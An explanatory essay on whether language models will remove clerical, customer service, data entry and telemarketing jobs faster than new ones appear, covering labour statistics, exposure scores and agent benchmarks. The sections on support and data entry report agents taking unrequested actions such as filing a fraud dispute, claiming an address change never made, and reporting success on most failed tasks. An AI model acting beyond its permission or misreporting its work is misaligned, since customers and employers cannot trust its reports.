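# Whether language models will remove clerical and customer service jobs faster than new jobs appear

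## The jobs at stake and the comparison being made

Clerical work is the office and administrative support that almost every organisation needs, such as answering customers, keeping records, sending bills and arranging appointments. Large language models are AI systems that can read and write ordinary language and, with speech software, hold a telephone conversation. Since much clerical work consists of reading, writing and talking, employers have begun to use these systems for parts of it. New technology has removed office jobs before, and other jobs appeared. The dispute this time is mostly about whether language models will remove clerical and customer service jobs faster than the economy produces new ones.

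The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US government agency that counts jobs and wages, has a broad office and administrative support category for people who prepare documents, track products and give information to the public. It includes secretaries, bookkeeping clerks and customer service representatives, as well as bank tellers, postal workers and emergency dispatchers. The BLS classifies telemarketers under sales, although their daily work is much like a call centre agent's. The US counts exclude call centre and back-office workers abroad who serve American customers.

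### What the workers do

Customer service representatives deal with customers mostly by telephone. Customers call to ask about products, cancel accounts or dispute bills. The representative finds the account, answers the question or makes the change, works out any charge, and records what the customer wanted and what happened. Some contacts need more judgement. O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists fifteen tasks for the job, including assessing whether a complaint is valid, reading an insurance policy to see if it covers a loss, refunding money, and passing unresolved grievances to another department.

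The work also varies by employer. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, retailers employ 15 percent of representatives and insurers 12 percent. Representatives in shops may spend hours on their feet helping customers in person, which no language model can do. Training typically takes two to four weeks, but representatives in finance and insurance may need several months, and some need a state licence.

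Data entry keyers read cheques, sales reports or bills and enter the figures into the right fields of a database. O*NET OnLine's *Data Entry Keyers* scores each of their tasks for importance. Finding and correcting errors scores 96, sorting and verifying data before entry 93, comparing entries with the source documents 89, and reading the documents and entering the data 88. The gaps are small, and the scores measure importance rather than hours, so they do not show that keyers spend most of their time checking. They do suggest that a system that copies text quickly but lets errors through would leave the more important part of the job undone.

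Telemarketers call businesses or households to sell something or ask for a donation. Much of what they say comes from a prepared script. They answer questions about the product and its price, take the customer's address and payment method, enter the order, note how each person reacted, and sometimes book an appointment for a sales representative. Nearly all the tasks listed in O*NET OnLine's *Telemarketers* consist of talking on the phone or recording the result. Forty-three percent of telemarketers reported dealing with rude or angry people every day.

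General office clerks are harder to describe because their duties often change from day to day with the employer's needs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *General Office Clerks* lists duties such as answering telephones, editing memos, sorting mail and receiving visitors. A university clerk may process applications, while a hospital clerk may file medical records.

### Large occupations and small ones

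The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* and, for telemarketers, its *Fastest declining occupations*. The pay figures exclude the self-employed, and the row for secretaries excludes legal, medical and executive secretaries.

| Occupation | US jobs, 2025 | Median annual pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | $44,770 |
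| General office clerks | 2,600,000 | $45,010 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 1,889,800 | $47,540 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | $50,670 |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | $41,340 |
| Telemarketers | 60,900 | $35,450 |
| All occupations | 170,280,800 | $50,980 |

Data entry and telemarketing, the jobs people most often name as doomed, together account for about 193,000 jobs, or roughly one in every 880 in the United States. The four large occupations in the table account for 8.7 million, about one in twenty. Losing every data entry and telemarketing job would equal a cut of a little more than 2 percent in those four occupations.

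The official projections show the same imbalance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of data entry keyers to fall by 25.5 percent between 2025 and 2035 and the number of telemarketers by 21.4 percent, a combined loss of 46,600 jobs. It expects the number of customer service representatives to fall by only 5.3 percent, but that is 141,800 jobs, about three times as many. So the answer depends mainly on the large occupations, where language models suit some tasks far better than others.

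### Tasks, jobs and three effects

A task is one unit of work, such as taking an order or correcting a record. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Automation means a machine does a task in place of a worker, and augmentation means it helps a worker who still does the task. The same software can do either. A language model that drafts a reply to a billing complaint augments the work of a representative who edits and sends it, but automates the task if the reply goes straight to the customer.

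Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, applies this distinction to its own usage records. It sorts conversations into five types, such as handing a task entirely to the model or asking it to check something, and classes each type as automation or augmentation. Customer service tasks, such as support for payment and billing problems, were common in traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own software, where a person is less often involved at each step.

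Automating a share of an occupation's tasks can eliminate a larger or smaller share of its jobs. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) finds that AI more commonly automates selected tasks than entire occupations, but that a job can still disappear when the remaining tasks are too few or too intermittent to sustain it. For example, if a data entry keyer's only remaining work is an hour a day of illegible forms, the employer may give that hour to a bookkeeper and close the post. By contrast, a general office clerk who no longer types memos still has visitors to receive and mail to sort, and may do more of both. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) notes that technology in general may change the mix of tasks in an occupation without changing the overall demand for it. Exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up,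 is therefore not a forecast of job loss.

Economists sort the consequences for employment into three effects, a scheme that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed:

- The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did.
- The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when cheaper production expands output.
- The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do.

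Theory alone does not settle whether the net effect on demand for labour is positive or negative. That depends on the relative size of the effects, according to *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The word "displacement" by itself can be confusing. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) uses it for the net fall in demand for labour, after both substitution and productivity gains are counted, whereas the "displacement effect" is the gross loss before any offset and will usually be larger.

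### An office of ten clerks

In a hypothetical office, ten clerks answer 3,000 customer requests a week. Each request takes eight minutes, so the work takes 400 hours, or 40 hours per clerk.

The firm starts using a language model that settles 40 percent of the requests without a person. The remaining 1,800 requests take 240 hours, which is enough work for six clerks, so the displacement effect is a loss of four jobs.

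Each request now costs the firm less on average. Suppose it lowers its prices, or opens a weekend line it could not afford before, and the number of requests rises by a third to 4,000. The model settles 1,600 of them. The clerks answer the other 2,400, which takes 320 hours, so the office needs eight people, including two whose jobs the productivity effect has brought back.

The model also creates work, because somebody has to read a sample of its answers, correct the accounts it changed wrongly and keep its reference material up to date. If those tasks fill 40 hours a week, the reinstatement effect is one more clerk, and the office ends up with nine clerks.

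The arithmetic fits in one line. If *a* is the share of requests that the model settles, *g* the growth in requests and *r* the number of jobs in new tasks, then

clerks employed = 10 × (1 − *a*) × (1 + *g*) + *r*

If clerks get no new tasks, an office that automates 40 percent of its requests needs 67 percent more requests to keep all ten clerks. An office that automates 80 percent needs five times its original number. The better the model gets, the more demand must grow to protect the clerks' jobs. This is a large part of why people who expect AI to keep improving quickly worry more than those who look at what it does today.

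Small changes to the assumptions matter a lot. The model probably takes the easy requests. If those took five minutes each and the rest took ten, the average was still eight minutes, but settling 40 percent of requests saves only a quarter of the hours, so seven and a half clerks stay instead of six. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) repeats a warning about "so-so automation", in which the machine is only marginally better than the person. If the model costs nearly as much as the four clerks it replaced, the firm has little saving to pass on, so requests hardly grow and almost nothing offsets the displacement effect.

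Augmentation can also reduce the number of people employed. Suppose the model only drafts replies and clerks still settle every request, but the time per request falls from eight minutes to 6.4. The original 3,000 requests then need eight clerks instead of ten. Whether the other two keep their jobs again depends on whether more requests arrive.

The example optimistically assumes that every gain stays inside the office. Customers who pay lower prices may spend the savings on restaurant meals, in which case the productivity effect creates a job for a cook. The firm may also give the job of checking the model to a software engineer.

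### Four separate questions

The narrowest question about AI and clerical work is whether an occupation shrinks. It is also the easiest to answer, because it only requires counting the people in the occupation. But that count is a poor guide to total employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, the most of any major occupational group, while total US employment grows by 5.9 million.

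But that rise in the total is weak evidence that the economy will absorb the clerks. The bureau assumes full employment in the final year and technological progress in line with the past, so its method more or less guarantees that other occupations make up for lost jobs. The bureau warns in a technical note that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much more rapidly than it has historically, so the 5.9 million figure is almost no use to someone who thinks language models are a break with the past.

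Whether total employment falls is therefore a separate question, and the unemployment rate is an imperfect guide to it. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. An employer that stops replacing clerks who leave cuts jobs without dismissing anyone. Some of the people it would have hired may stay in education or stop looking for work, so the unemployment rate does not count them.

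The comparison also depends on timing. Suppose AI removes 100,000 clerical jobs a year, and new jobs appear at the same rate but only from the third year on. The two rates match from then on, but the 200,000 jobs lost in the first two years are not replaced until job creation exceeds job loss for a while. An economist looking back over thirty years might see no problem and overlook the hardship of clerks who lost their jobs in the first year.

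Even if new jobs appear in time, they may not go to the people who lost the old ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Forget coders. The real AI threat is in the back office* reports that after many secretarial jobs disappeared in the 1980s and 1990s, women went to college in record numbers, which opened the way to better-paid careers. Women who did not attend college ended up in retail, hospitality and healthcare, often in physically demanding jobs with low pay and little chance of promotion. Eliza Forsythe, an economist at the University of Illinois who has studied those earlier waves of automation, said that only the college-educated women gained employment without a fall in wages. Most of the occupations in the table above require no more than a high school diploma.

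### What "faster" means

Language models remove jobs "faster" than new ones appear if they remove more jobs in a year than appear in the same year. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) builds a formal model around a similar comparison, between the rate at which AI displaces labour and the rate at which new tasks for people appear, but it measures the outcome by labour's share of income rather than the number of jobs. That share can fall even when the number of jobs does not. For example, an office might keep ten clerks while wages become a smaller part of the value it produces.

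A percentage fall in employment can be compared with the pace of job creation only if it comes with a time period. A 5.3 percent fall in customer service employment would remove about 14,000 jobs a year if it took a decade, but about 142,000 if it took one year. An economy might struggle with the faster loss even if it could easily absorb the slower one. Predictions of mass unemployment also need a time period. AI industry leaders have walked back some of these predictions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

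Job openings should not count as new jobs in this comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 289,500 openings a year for customer service representatives over the coming decade, even though it expects the occupation to shrink. All of those openings come from people leaving the occupation, so filling them all would not increase the number of jobs.

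## How exposure is measured and which jobs rank highest

Researchers usually score an occupation's exposure by listing its tasks and judging whether a language model could do each one or speed it up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later scores build on. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They aimed to measure how much time a model could save, not how many workers an employer could do without.

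### From a list of tasks to a score

The team took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O*NET. Raters asked of each task whether a worker of average skill could finish it in half the time or less with a language model. The result also had to be good enough that the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped. Each task got one of three labels:

- E0 (no exposure): the model does not halve the time, or it makes the result worse.
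- E1 (direct exposure): an ordinary chat window is enough to halve the time.
- E2 (exposure through software): a chat window is not enough, but software built around the model could halve the time, for example by searching a company's records.

The instructions describe an early 2023 model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it. They place tasks with a high degree of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, in E0. Their examples of E2 software include a program that suggests replies for customer service agents to use in real time.

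Eloundou and colleagues turn the labels into three scores for each occupation. The lowest, α, counts only the E1 tasks, and the highest, ζ, counts the E1 and E2 tasks equally. Their main score lies between them:

β = share of tasks rated E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks rated E2

The half weight reflects the extra investment an employer must make before an E2 task gets any faster. One half is a convention, not an estimate of how many firms will build the software.

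### Five customer service tasks scored by hand

The tasks and labels below are an illustration and not published ratings.

| Task | Label | Reason | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a complaint sent by email | E1 | The model can draft the text from the email | 1 |
| Summarise a written chat for the customer's file | E1 | The text is short enough to paste in | 1 |
| Check whether a long insurance policy covers a loss | E2 | The policy exceeds 2,000 words | 0.5 |
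| Find a disputed charge and refund it | E2 | The model needs access to the account | 0.5 |
| Show a customer in a shop how a product works | E0 | The task takes place in person | 0 |

The points add up to 3 out of a possible 5, so β is 60 percent. For the same job, α is 40 percent and ζ is 80 percent, so the score can double depending only on how extra software is counted. Eloundou and colleagues also give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones in some calculations. If the shop demonstration is the only supplemental task here, β rises to 67 percent.

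These numbers don't measure the share of working hours that the model would save. If every task takes a fifth of the day and the model exactly halves the time for each exposed task, the chat window alone saves 20 percent of the day, and adding the software raises that to 40 percent. The true saving could be larger, because "at least half" includes tasks that no longer need a person at all. β gives a task the same points whether the model halves the time a person spends on it or eliminates it.

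Weighting tasks equally also fails to account for how much time workers spend on each one. A call centre representative may spend most of the day on billing and never demonstrate a product. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out tasks' importance produces some curious results, such as a reasonably high score for barbers.

The labels depend on who assigns them. One set came from people familiar with language models, and another from an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Under the β scoring, the human and GPT-4 labels agreed about 66 percent of the time. The human raters did not come from a broad range of occupations, so many were judging work they had never done.

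The human raters gave their highest β scores to survey researchers, writers and interpreters. GPT-4 gave correspondence clerks 95 percent even on α, and it gave legal secretaries 100 percent on ζ. The ζ score is not much use for ranking, since GPT-4 gave 86 occupations 100 percent.

Clerical jobs did not stand out as a group in the 2023 ratings. Occupations that need three to twelve months of preparation, such as customer service representatives and hospital orderlies, had an average exposure score (β) of 16 percent from the human raters and 20 percent from GPT-4. Occupations that usually need a bachelor's degree averaged about 50 percent. Customer service moved towards the top of the rankings once researchers looked at what people used the models for.

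### Measures built from usage records

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports, sorts Claude conversations into automation and augmentation. It also uses software to match a sample of the conversations to O*NET tasks. Automation includes simple instructions, such as "translate this document", and conversations where the user only gives feedback on the model's attempts.

Businesses connect Claude to their own software through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic (2025) classified 77 percent of this business use as automation, compared with about half of conversations on its chat service, Claude.ai.

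The 77 percent is a share of API traffic, not of firms, jobs or working hours. It is also out of date, because Anthropic found that automation in API traffic had fallen sharply in a sample from February 2026. Coding tools had by then come to generate a large share of that traffic, so the fall may have little to do with customer service. Anthropic still expected tasks to become more exposed to automation as they moved from chat to the API.

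In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, published in March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined these records with the 2023 ratings into a measure they call observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible for a language model and the records show enough work-related use of Claude for it. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

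Suppose the representative in the table spends 60 percent of the day on disputed charges, 20 percent on email replies, 10 percent on summaries and 5 percent on each of the other two tasks. Suppose also that, in the records, software handles disputed charges by itself, people use Claude to help draft replies, and the other tasks have too little use to count. Observed exposure is then 60 + (0.5 × 20) = 70 percent, while β with the same time weights is 62.5 percent. Observed exposure can exceed β because an E2 task never gets more than half weight in β but gets full weight in observed exposure once somebody has built the software and put it to work.

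Computer programmers rank first on this measure, at 75 percent. Customer service representatives come second, at over 70 percent, because their main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic. Data entry keyers score 67 percent. Thirty percent of US workers are in occupations whose tasks appeared too rarely to register.

In most occupations, observed exposure is still far below theoretical exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory put theoretical exposure in computing and mathematical jobs at 94 percent and observed exposure at 33 percent. They put theoretical exposure in office and administrative support at 90 percent, which seems high for a β score. It would require at least 80 percent of the work to consist of tasks that a chat window can speed up without extra software, but a lot of office work depends on company records. It is safer to treat the 90 percent figure as a ceiling.

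Usage records cover only one company's customers. They show which tasks people did with Claude, but not whether those people work in the matching occupations. A shop owner who uses Claude to answer customers may raise the score for customer service representatives without employing any.

The newest release of the index, from mid-2026, adds a survey in which Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could already do on its own. Their answers tended to be higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. But about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers, so the survey is a poor guide to what clerks think.

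### The official US categories

The US government published its own exposure classification in August 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes how it combines five existing measures. Three are theoretical: the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, a similar set assigned by an older OpenAI model, and a 2020 measure based on a survey that linked ten AI applications to human abilities. The other two use records from Claude and from Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

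The bureau first converts every score into a percentile rank. An occupation that scores higher than 90 percent of the others gets 0.9, no matter how much higher it scores. For each occupation, the bureau then takes the median of the theoretical ranks and the median of the usage ranks. If an occupation's theoretical ranks are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.85 and its usage ranks are 0.90 and 0.98, the medians are 0.80 and 0.94. A clustering algorithm uses these pairs to sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

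The top group contains 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. It includes customer service representatives. The categories rank occupations only against each other, so if language models became twice as good at every job, no occupation would change category.

The bureau warns that its categories do not distinguish automation from augmentation and are not employment forecasts. It also says that the theoretical measures are based on AI no more capable than what existed in mid-2023. This is a serious limitation for clerical work, because the 2023 instructions describe a model that could not take in a long insurance policy, while Claude can now work on its own for hours. Dominski and Lee (2025) tried to update the ratings by having newer models, including ChatGPT 4o, score the tasks again, but any fixed set of ratings will also become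 outdated.

The five measures are also not fully independent. The older OpenAI model applied the framework of Eloundou and colleagues, and observed exposure counts only tasks that passed their test. If their rules are wrong about telephone work, three of the five measures may be wrong about it too.

### The global picture

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has an index of jobs' exposure to generative AI that covers countries at all income levels. According to Harrington's *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*, the index draws on nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments. Data entry clerks, payroll clerks and typists rank highest. About a quarter of the world's jobs have some exposure, but only 3.3 percent fall into the highest exposure group.

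Women hold a disproportionate share of those jobs, mainly because so many women do clerical work. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reports that the most exposed group accounts for 4.7 percent of women's employment worldwide and 2.4 percent of men's. In high-income countries it accounts for 9.6 percent of women's employment, nearly three times the share for men.

In rich countries, 34 percent of jobs have some degree of exposure, compared with 11 percent in poor ones. The ILO cautions that lower exposure does not mean lower risk, since even a little automation can hurt workers where labour protections are weak. National averages can also hide a large exposed group. The Philippines, where many American companies send their call centre work, is among the economies where more than 40 percent of women's jobs are exposed, according to Manila Bulletin's *ILO Filipino womens jobs face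 higher exposure to GenAI* (2026).

### Why the rankings differ

Data entry ranks near the top in both the ILO index and the usage records. Reading documents and entering their contents makes up most of the job, so its score depends little on how tasks are weighted. The scores may understate the threat because they mostly concern language models. According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects data entry workers to be replaced by mobile data capture and optical character recognition, which turns images of text into data.

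Customer service ranks higher in usage records than it does under the original method. Representatives need the customer's account for most of their work, so many of their tasks are rated E2 and get half weight in β. Companies have since connected language models to their support systems, and the usage-based score gives that work full weight.

Exposure scores for secretarial work depend more on assumptions about software. Legal secretaries reach 100 percent only on the measure that counts every task a model could speed up with additional software. A secretary who mostly drafts letters would score high even without that software, but the score for one who mostly arranges meetings depends on whether the model can use the office calendar and whether other people will deal with it. Eloundou and colleagues found that their human and machine raters both had trouble rating tasks that would require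 several people to change their habits.

Devdiscourse's *ILO Warns Generative AI Could Impact Women’s Jobs Twice as Much* lists receptionists with secretaries and payroll clerks among the clerical jobs where women are heavily represented. Receptionists both answer phones and receive visitors, and receiving visitors would probably count as E0 under the 2023 rules. A receptionist who mainly answers calls is therefore much more exposed than one who mainly signs people in, although both have the same job title and official score.

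Telemarketers' exposure score depends almost entirely on how raters judge the telephone call. Suppose four of their five tasks take place during a call. If a rater decides that the call needs a human, those tasks add nothing to β. If a model could handle the call with extra speech software, they add 40 percentage points, and if it needs no extra software, they add 80. This one judgement could move telemarketing from near the bottom of a ranking to near the top.

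Usage records are also an incomplete measure of exposure. Anthropic reports that sales and outreach work, such as drafting cold emails and researching potential customers, at least doubled its share of Claude's API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. A firm that sells by automated email may stop paying for sales calls, even though the software never makes one. Task-based scores can miss this kind of substitution.

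### From exposure to job loss

Web developers are in the same top group as customer service representatives. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to grow by nearly 4 percent for web developers and fall by 5 percent for representatives by 2035, according to TechInformed. The bureau expects the decline because it thinks better speech and language processing will let computers handle more customer interactions.

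These projections do not require a large difference in demand growth. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of work by 30 percent in both occupations. Demand would then have to rise by about 49 percent for web development jobs to grow by 4 percent, and by about 36 percent for customer service jobs to fall by only 5 percent. Exposure scores do not measure demand, so they cannot be used to determine which occupation would gain jobs and which would lose them.

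The contrast shows that the bureau does not treat exposure as job loss, but it is not evidence that the bureau is right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that staff use exposure to decide which occupations to research first, then adjust the projections conservatively where they find convincing evidence of a change.

This also weakens one argument in favour of the scores. Massenkoff and McCrory find that each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure goes with 0.6 points less projected growth over a decade, which they see as some validation of their measure. At that rate, an occupation at 70 percent would grow only about 4 points less than one at zero. The projections are also not fully independent, since the bureau consulted earlier exposure scores when making them. Using the 2023 ratings alone, they find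 no such relationship.

Actual employment data would be a better test than projections, but the evidence by exposure group is still hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) describe their findings in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* as early, descriptive indicators rather than causal estimates.

Economists also disagree about how exposure should affect a job. One view is that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but less so when it is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can put more effort into the others. This would help a customer service representative who can move from billing questions to difficult complaints, but would do little for a data entry keyer, whose few exposed tasks are almost the whole job.

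In Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's model, employment effects may appear only once AI has taken on every task in a job. If they are right, an occupation could become steadily more exposed for years with little change in employment and then shrink quickly when AI takes on the last few tasks.

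## What current AI systems do in customer support, data entry and telemarketing

Customer support companies now use AI agents, which are language models that can produce text or speech and also take actions in software, such as issuing a refund. An agent has to get a series of small steps right to settle a request without help from a human worker.

### One refund request from start to finish

Suppose a customer contacts a shop about a kettle she bought six weeks ago. The lid has cracked and she wants her money back.

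The agent first confirms who she is by asking for her name, email address and order number and comparing them with the shop's records. In a written chat she can paste the order number, but on the phone the agent has to recognize it from her speech. Identity checks were the main bottleneck in the failed test calls that Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues examined in *τ-Voice* (2026). The agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and they could do nothing else without the right account.

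Next the agent searches the shop's documents for the returns policy. Suppose one document gives customers 30 days to return unwanted goods and another gives them a year to return faulty ones. An agent that finds only the 30-day rule will wrongly refuse the refund. An agent can also misapply the rules after finding them. *τ-knowledge*, a test built by Sierra, a company that sells AI support agents, uses a fictional bank with 698 documents. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model completed 25.5 percent of the tasks at the first try. Even when the researchers supplied the relevant documents, the best result was only about 40 percent, so most of the failures came from applying the rules.

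The agent then has to use the shop's software. Developers give it a list of commands, such as looking up an order or refunding it. To issue a refund, the model writes the command's name, the order number and the amount, and ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as text. The shop can set hard limits in that software, such as rejecting any refund above $100, whatever the model writes.

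The kettle is faulty and less than a year old, so the agent should approve the refund. Requests that the rules forbid are harder. In an example from Yao, Shinn and colleagues' *τ-bench* (2024), an airline passenger wants to change a basic economy ticket, and the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. Agents also sometimes act without permission. Sierra found models that took all the right actions and then, for example, filed a fraud dispute for a customer who only needed a replacement card.

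The agent's reply sometimes doesn't match what happened in the software. In one of Ray and colleagues' test calls, the agent told the caller "I've updated your shipping address" without having sent any command. A customer who is wrongly told that a refund has been issued will hang up satisfied and call back when the money doesn't arrive.

If an AI agent can't solve a customer's problem, it should transfer the customer to a human representative, along with a record of what it has already tried. If it keeps trying until the customer is furious, the representative will have a harder job than if the customer had reached a person at the start.

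Small failure rates add up over a contact like this. If each of six steps works 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, the agent completes all six only 74 percent of the time.

### Scores on customer service tests

Yao, Shinn and colleagues designed τ-bench to test whether an AI agent can handle a customer's request from start to finish. The agent talks to a second language model that plays the customer. The agent can use a mock company's database and has to follow the company's written policy. It passes only if the database ends up in the correct state, so an agent that is polite but changes the wrong order fails.

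In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61 percent of the retail tasks and 35 percent of the airline tasks. When it tried each retail task eight times, it passed only about 25 percent of them every time. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, that figure would have been about 2 percent (0.61 to the eighth power), so it must have failed repeatedly on some tasks and rarely on others. This is useful to an employer who can tell in advance which requests are difficult and send those to people.

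In March 2026, Sierra's *τ-voice* reported that the best text models passed about 85 percent of a set of retail, airline and telecoms tasks, while voice agents passed 26 to 38 percent under realistic phone conditions. Voice agents have improved quickly, so those voice scores were out of date within months. On the same tasks, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives a score of 30.4 percent to OpenAI's August 2025 voice model and 79.9 percent to the best model of mid-November 2026.

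The results in the table vary with the kind of work. The two voice scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* and the banking score from its *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses Sierra's fictional bank. The last row comes from the *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* by Zapier, which sells software that connects office applications. In Zapier's test, the agent works alone and cannot ask questions.

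| Work | Best score in late 2026 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks by voice with real people, such as booking a dentist | 94.8% | Grok Voice 3.0 |
| Retail, airline and telecoms requests by phone, with simulated callers | 79.9% | Phonic 1 |
| Banking requests in writing, with simulated customers | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max |
| Support work across several office applications | 46% | Gemini 4 Carbon |

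The banking tasks are hard partly because they require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 commands each. Requests also get harder when the customer has to do part of the work, such as changing a setting on a phone. *DuplexWorld* (2026) reports that scores on a 2025 version of τ-bench fell by 18 to 25 points when agents had to guide a user instead of acting alone.

Simulated customers make the tests easier in some ways. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customer is more patient than a real caller and has a perfect memory. Their test also covers only English, with synthetic accents.

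### Resolution rates in real deployments

Vendors of AI support systems advertise the resolution rate, which is the share of customer contacts that a system settles without passing them to a person. "Settles" can mean several things. The software company Intercom, for example, counts a contact as resolved by its support agent, Fin, when the customer confirms that the issue is solved or doesn't follow up.

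Suppose 1,000 customers write to a shop. The AI agent answers 900 of them, and 720 of those never reach a person. The shop can report a resolution rate of 80 percent if it counts only the customers the agent answered, or 72 percent if it counts everyone. Of the 720 customers, 300 confirm that their problem is solved and 420 say nothing. Most of the silent customers probably got what they needed, but some gave up, phoned instead or disputed the charge with their bank. If 100 of the silent customers still had their problem, the agent solved the problem for 62 percent of everyone who wrote in. A shop could also raise its reported rate by hiding the button for reaching a person.

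Human representatives also leave many problems unsolved. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 service chats from August 2024 on Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's shopping site. People handled nearly all of these chats, and after 43 percent of all the chats, the customer made contact again about the same issue within seven days. It would therefore be unfair to expect an AI agent to solve every problem.

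Vendors measured almost all the published resolution rates themselves. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* gives an average range of 40 to 60 percent for new deployments in 2026 and calls 60 to 80 percent a good result for mature ones. Intercom reported that Fin's average across its customers was 54 percent in April 2025 and had reached 76 percent by 2026. Intercom's *Transformation in action* reports that the company has automated 81 percent of its own customer service.

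Other vendors advertise results for individual customers. Sierra gives a rate of 90 percent for the corporate card company Ramp. Its rival Decagon gives 80 percent for the language-learning company Duolingo, but that is a "deflection" rate, which only means that the contacts did not reach a person. Decagon's glossary gives a range of 25 to 45 percent for financial services.

The widest survey, *What Is a Good AI Resolution Rate?*, comes from another vendor, My AskAI. It reports a median resolution rate of 70 percent across 195 deployments, with half of them between 56 and 80 percent, and warns that most published numbers are best-case. AI agents now probably handle more than half of contacts on their own at many companies that have set them up carefully. They probably solve a smaller share of problems, but none of these figures show how much smaller.

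### Data entry

To enter an invoice, a system has to read the document, pick out fields such as the supplier and the amount, check them, and write them into the right record. A mistake in any one field can spoil the entry. If a system gets 99 percent of fields right and a form has twenty of them, only about 82 percent of forms will be free of errors.

Exceptions cause much of the difficulty. Zapier's test covers office work in general, but many of its traps would be familiar to a data entry keyer. In one task the agent has to mark a sale to Meridian Corp as won, in a database that also contains Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. A spreadsheet lists two exchange rates, one out of date. The agent also has to find an email containing the rule for who should be told about the sale.

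On Zapier's finance tasks, where one wrong detail fails the whole task, the best model scores 65 percent. An employer would still get some value from work that is nearly right, but not from a payment sent to the wrong recipient.

The agents also tend to report success when they have failed. In one analysis that Zapier cites, this happened in 72 percent of failures by Anthropic's Opus, 84 percent by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 91 percent by Google's Gemini. The analysis covers older models than the current leaders, but the problem matters for data entry jobs. One keyer can check the few forms a system flags as uncertain, but if the system reports every form as finished, the employer has to pay someone to check them all or accept the errors.

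### Sales calls by synthetic voice

Current voice models can do each part of a telemarketer's call, from following the script to recording a payment method. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced a model that translates live speech from more than 70 languages into 13, which could let one system sell in languages for which a call centre cannot hire staff. Claw Times reported in April 2026 that a voice model from Elon Musk's xAI was handling live customer calls for the satellite internet service Starlink.

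Voice agents' accuracy in taking down exact details remains a concern. *음성 대 음성 벤치마킹 방법론*, the Korean edition of Artificial Analysis' methods page, describes a test in which a voice agent calls a customer on behalf of a clinic, garage or hotel to collect one missing item, such as an email address. The agent gets credit only if it records the item correctly under three sound conditions. The page also introduces a new version of the phone test, adopted in December 2026, whose scores are not comparable with the 79.9 percent above.

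None of these tests measures persuasion. People may hang up on a synthetic voice more often than on a person, so it may sell less per call. It could still replace telemarketers if its calls are cheap enough. Suppose a person's call costs $3 and 2 percent of calls end in a sale, so each sale costs $150. If a synthetic call costs 30 cents and only 0.5 percent of calls end in a sale, each sale costs $60. The synthetic voice would then be the cheaper way to sell, at least until the list of people to call runs out.

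US law restricts AI cold calls more than AI customer support. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that calls with AI-generated voices fall under its existing restrictions on robocalls, which generally require the recipient's prior consent. This requirement doesn't apply when a customer phones a company for help.

### The cost of a contact

Companies pay about $0.99 to $1.50 when AI resolves a customer's issue, compared with roughly $10 to $15 when a person does, according to *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* by the investment research firm Sacra. The cost for a person must include far more than the time spent with the customer. At the median US pay for customer service representatives, about $21.50 an hour, $10 covers 28 minutes of work. On Taobao, workers spent about four minutes of active time on each chat, which would cost about $1.50 at US pay. Idle time, supervision,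 training and office space probably make up much of the difference, and a company that switches to AI saves that money only if it cuts those expenses too.

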